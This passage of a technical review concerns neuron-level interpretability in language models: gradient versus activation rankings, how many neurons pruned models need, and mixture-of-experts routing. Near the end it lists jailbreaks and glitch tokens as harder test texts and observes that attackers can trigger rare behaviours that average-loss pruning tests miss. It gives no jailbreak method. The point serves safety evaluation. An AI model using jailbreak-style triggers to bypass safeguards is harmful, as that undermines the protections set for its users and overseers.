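The search can also miss groups. It scores and ablates neurons only at the last token, so it can't find a group that processes a number or a name at an earlier token. At any one threshold, Leiden puts each neuron in a single group, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Neurons involved in a rare behaviour may share too few prompts to be linked. A prompt without a passing group may therefore still depend on a small set of neurons that the search missed.

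### Ranking by activation or by effect

Before relying on gradient scores, Shilov and colleagues checked them against the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified for arithmetic. They averaged each layer 18 neuron's score over 256 prompts per task and took the 40 neurons with the highest averages.

| Task | Known neurons among the top 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 | 60.7% |
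| Hours | 20 of 26 | 76.9% |
| Months | 13 of 16 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 | 93.3% |

Choosing 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons at random would recover fewer than one of the 28 addition neurons on average. Still, the gradient scores missed 11 of the 28, even when averaged over many prompts of the same kind.

Shilov and colleagues then repeated the whole search with eight rules for ranking neurons, this time on one million prompts. Each rule chose five neurons per layer, and the researchers ran the same causal tests on the resulting groups, using the same 852,263 prompts. The table shows the share of prompts covered by up to 10,000 groups.

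| Ranking rule | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top token's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token's log-probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top token's log-probability alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
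| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

For the last row, they took the groups that were found with the first rule and had passed on at least one prompt, then randomly swapped neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffled groups contain neurons that matter on some prompts, but not in their original combinations. They probably still pass on some prompts because one critical neuron, like the one in the copying group, can make any group containing it pass. So part of the 9.94 percent may also come from strong single neurons.

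Groups built from the most active neurons covered slightly fewer prompts than these scrambled groups. The difference is small enough that another shuffle might reverse it, but activation alone did far worse than any rule that used a gradient. Correcting activation for the length of a neuron's output vector or for the neuron's usual activation didn't help. Multiplying the gradient by activation, however, raised coverage from 6.31 to 9.94 percent, so a neuron's activation seems to be informative mainly when combined with how sensitive the output is to that neuron.

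Despite this comparison, the most active neurons on a given prompt may still affect the model's prediction. Shilov and colleagues tested groups that recur across prompts, and a neuron could be very active and important on one prompt without belonging to such a group. They also kept only five neurons per layer, or 0.03 percent. A much larger set of highly active neurons might preserve a prediction even if the top five do not.

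## Running a model on only its most active neurons

Five neurons per layer may be too few for a fair test of activation. A more generous test is to keep the few hundred most active neurons in each layer at each token, set the others to zero, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If pruning raises a model's loss by 2.9 percent, from 2.0 to 2.058, the geometric mean of p falls by about 5.6 percent.

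### 320 neurons out of 4,096

Tigges and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in their study. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every neuron computes an activation at every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead divides the neurons in each of its 40 layers into 256 experts of 512 neurons each, according to the model card in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*. At each token, a router scores the experts and the model runs only the top eight. It multiplies each expert's output by a weight that depends on the router's score and adds the results, so a neuron's contribution depends on its expert's weight as well as its own activation. An additional shared expert runs on every token.

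The eight chosen experts in each layer contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among them, or 7.8 percent, and zeroed the rest, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The loss rose by 2.9 percent, and they conclude that the neurons are "functionally sparse".

Some models are designed to have a similar share of active neurons. Nemotron-H-8B uses a squared ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, and *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.7 percent of its activations were exactly zero on average, compared with 50 to 90 percent in the 2021 Wikipedia model. *Spark Transformer* (2025) describes a model trained from the start to keep only about 8 percent of its neurons active. Removing the inactive neurons in such models doesn't change the output. The weak activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are rarely exactly zero, so the 2.9 percent measures what they normally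 contribute.

This is good evidence that the strongest activations carry most of what the experts contribute to ordinary predictions. But the experiment keeps 320 neurons in each of 40 layers, or 12,800 per token, and doesn't show which of them matter. Many could be like the highly active neurons in BERT, which barely affected the answer. The test wouldn't reveal this, because keeping such neurons would do no harm.

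### Reasoning and double-negative activations

A pruned model can lose more ability than a small rise in its loss suggests. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the pruned model's reasoning with double-negative activations, which implies that pruning by strength alone had damaged it.

A gated neuron's gate value and input value can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. When both values are negative, the activation is positive but usually small, because the gate is nearly closed. The activation is about 8.6 when both values are 3, but only about 0.43 when both are −3. Keeping only the largest activations will therefore discard nearly all the cases where both values are negative. In the dense models that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined, for most neurons,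 few large activations occurred with a negative gate value.

Many small activations can add up to more than one large one. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add a vector of length 0.4, in unrelated directions. Their sum has a length of about 12.6, which is more than a single vector of length 8.6. If the directions partly agree, the sum is even longer.

Reasoning is also more fragile than ordinary prediction because an answer may depend on many steps. If pruning added a 1 percent chance of a mistake that ruins the answer at each of 200 steps, only about 13 percent of the previously correct solutions would still be correct, though the average loss per token might hardly change.

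### Smaller shares, larger numbers

The result from Tigges and colleagues covers one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai let the loss rise by at most 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit, rather than fixing the share of neurons to keep.

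In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
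| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The last column exaggerates the differences between families because the Gemma models span a hundredfold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold range. The number of neurons needed grows roughly 4.5-fold in Gemma and 1.8-fold in Granite for each tenfold increase in parameters.

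The budget is also slightly stricter for larger models, because they usually have a lower loss and 2.9 percent of a lower loss is a smaller absolute rise. This could explain some of the growth in the table, but it is very unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, had already found the trend in shares by a different method. They kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen fraction of the total. With a fraction of 0.8, this rule keeps three neurons if the activations are 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, but five if they are 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, because the activity is spread more evenly. They then looked for the highest share of activations they could remove while keeping at least 99 percent of a model's accuracy on standard benchmarks. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5,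 this share was generally higher for larger models.

Even a small proportion of a model's neurons can therefore be far more than anyone can inspect. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. At five seconds per label, a person would need about 400 hours to read the labels for a single token.

Many of those labels would also be unreliable. Descriptions are most precise for activations above the 97th or below the 3rd percentile of a neuron's range, which make up at most 6 percent of all activations. If a model has to keep 21.5 percent of its activations, at least 72 percent of those it keeps must fall outside these ranges. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a matching decline in Gemma 3 4B, using an automated test of how well texts that activate a unit can be told apart from other texts. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when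 the texts came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

### Counting the shared expert

The 7.8 percent figure leaves out the shared expert, which has 512 neurons and runs in full. With the shared expert included, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B keeps 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and routed neurons together, keeping only 12 percent produced the same rise in loss, presumably because many neurons in the shared expert are weak on any given token.

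For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 12% of the active neurons is about 22,000 per token across 40 layers. The smallest Qwen3 model needed 31,000, although it has nearly 60 times fewer parameters. The number of neurons needed therefore depends on architecture as well as size. The router in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B excludes 248 of the 256 experts before the neurons are ranked, and a dense model has no such step. The number can still grow with size within a mixture-of-experts family. The larger of two Granite models needed more neurons, mostly because it has more layers.

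### How much of the selectivity comes from the router

The router may also explain why expert neurons seem easier to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) tested how well classifiers could detect concepts from only a few neurons. They found expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and the gap widened as the router activated fewer experts.

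Suppose a neuron's weights make it fire equally strongly on "import" in computer code and on "Gospel" in religious texts. In a dense model, its top examples would include both. In a mixture-of-experts model whose router sends only code to that neuron's expert, its top examples would all be code, even though its weights are the same. inneratom-ai attributes much of the selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models to this effect of routing.

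For the purpose of explaining a prediction, the neuron in this example is selective, because it never runs on "Gospel". But the explanation should then include the router's choices, which may be hard to describe. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether routers sort tokens by subject or by the identity of the token and the geometry of the model's internal states. If a router follows geometry, a list of the chosen experts may mean little to a reader.

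### Keeping only dozens per layer

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested much smaller sets of 32 to 128 neurons per layer. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons in each layer, so 64 neurons are 0.6 percent of a layer. With no other change, the pruned model's predictions were far from the original's. The error in the layers' outputs was larger than if each layer had always produced its average output.

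Part of the problem is probably a normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each feed-forward layer. Pruning shortens the layer's output vector, and the normalisation scales it back to its usual length, which magnifies the remaining neurons' contributions.

In their paper, Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a correction matrix for each layer to multiply the pruned output. The KL divergence from the original model fell below that of transcoders, though the layer outputs were still less accurate. Because the matrix receives only the kept neurons' output, most of the information it used must have come from those neurons, apart from a constant term.

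That makes a few dozen neurons per layer look much more capable than they do in the untrained test. But the correction also changes what each neuron does. A neuron that normally adds the vector v now adds Wv, where W is the matrix. This may raise the scores of different tokens, so labels based on v might no longer fit. The corrected model is therefore a close imitation built from the strongest neurons, and its success doesn't show that the original model could run on them.

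### What an average can hide

Suppose one kind of token makes up one in 1,000 tokens of the test text. The full model predicts these tokens with 90 percent probability, and pruning lowers this to 1 percent. The loss on these tokens rises by 4.5, but the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0045. If the original loss was 2.0, a 2.9 percent rise is 0.058. The model could therefore lose twelve abilities of this kind before its average loss rose by 2.9 percent.

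Two changes to a model can raise its average loss equally but damage different abilities. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* tests a small set of neurons whose outputs deviate strongly from a bell curve. The experimenters zeroed only the negative inputs to these neurons' nonlinear function. As a control, they did the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons, enough to raise perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by the same amount. Changing the small set sharply reduced performance on two grammar tests, while the control left it largely intact. The control did more harm on other benchmarks.

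Szatkowski and colleagues found that the amount of pruning a model tolerates also differs substantially between benchmarks, and that models generally tolerate more pruning on tasks they already do well. A single figure for a model is therefore likely to overstate how much pruning it tolerates on tasks it does poorly.

Some behaviours may never occur in the test text at all, in which case even a separate score for each type of token wouldn't reveal the damage. This is the basis of the objection by testingthewaters, who argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in new situations and asks which documents Tigges and colleagues used. The post proposes several harder kinds of text:

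- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process;
- random strings of words;
- "glitch tokens", which are known to provoke strange replies;
- system prompts and other texts that receive special emphasis in training;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

The objection is strongest for safety research, because an attacker chooses the prompt. A behaviour that appears once in a billion ordinary tokens has no measurable effect on average loss, but someone who knows how to trigger it can do so every time. Repeating the pruning test on these texts would be fairly easy, and a useful start would be to compare how many neurons the model needs on jailbreaks and on web pages. Ordinary text is still a reasonable choice for explaining ordinary predictions.

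### One prediction may need far fewer neurons

Defenders of neuron-level explanations can reply that explaining one prediction doesn't require preserving the model's whole output. The pruning test requires the kept neurons to reproduce the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while a person usually wants to know why the model preferred one token to another. Neurons that raise the scores of "is" and "are" by the same amount affect the loss but not the choice between them.

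Many neurons also add information that the current prediction doesn't use. When a model reads "Beats Music", its neurons add associations with headphones, streaming and Apple, any of which might help predict later tokens. The loss over a long text reflects the effect of removing all these associations, but answering a question about who owns Beats Music requires only the one with Apple.

The cases with small circuits support this reply. Counting a neuron separately at each token position, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of what neurons contributed to subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, and 28 neurons carried most of one layer's contribution to addition. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives further evidence that those 28 neurons matter for addition. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that matched them, accuracy fell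 from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

However, these small numbers came from easier tests than the pruning test, which zeroes the weak neurons in every layer. The agreement experiment set the other neurons to their averages, which preserved their routine contributions, and the addition experiment left the other 31 layers intact. Part of the gap between 200 and 286,000 comes from this difference, but nobody has run both kinds of test on the same prompts to measure how much.

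Not all predictions have such small circuits. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The searches that found small groups ranked neurons by their effect on a chosen output, such as the margin between two verb forms. Someone monitoring a model for unanticipated harmful behaviour has no such output to start from.
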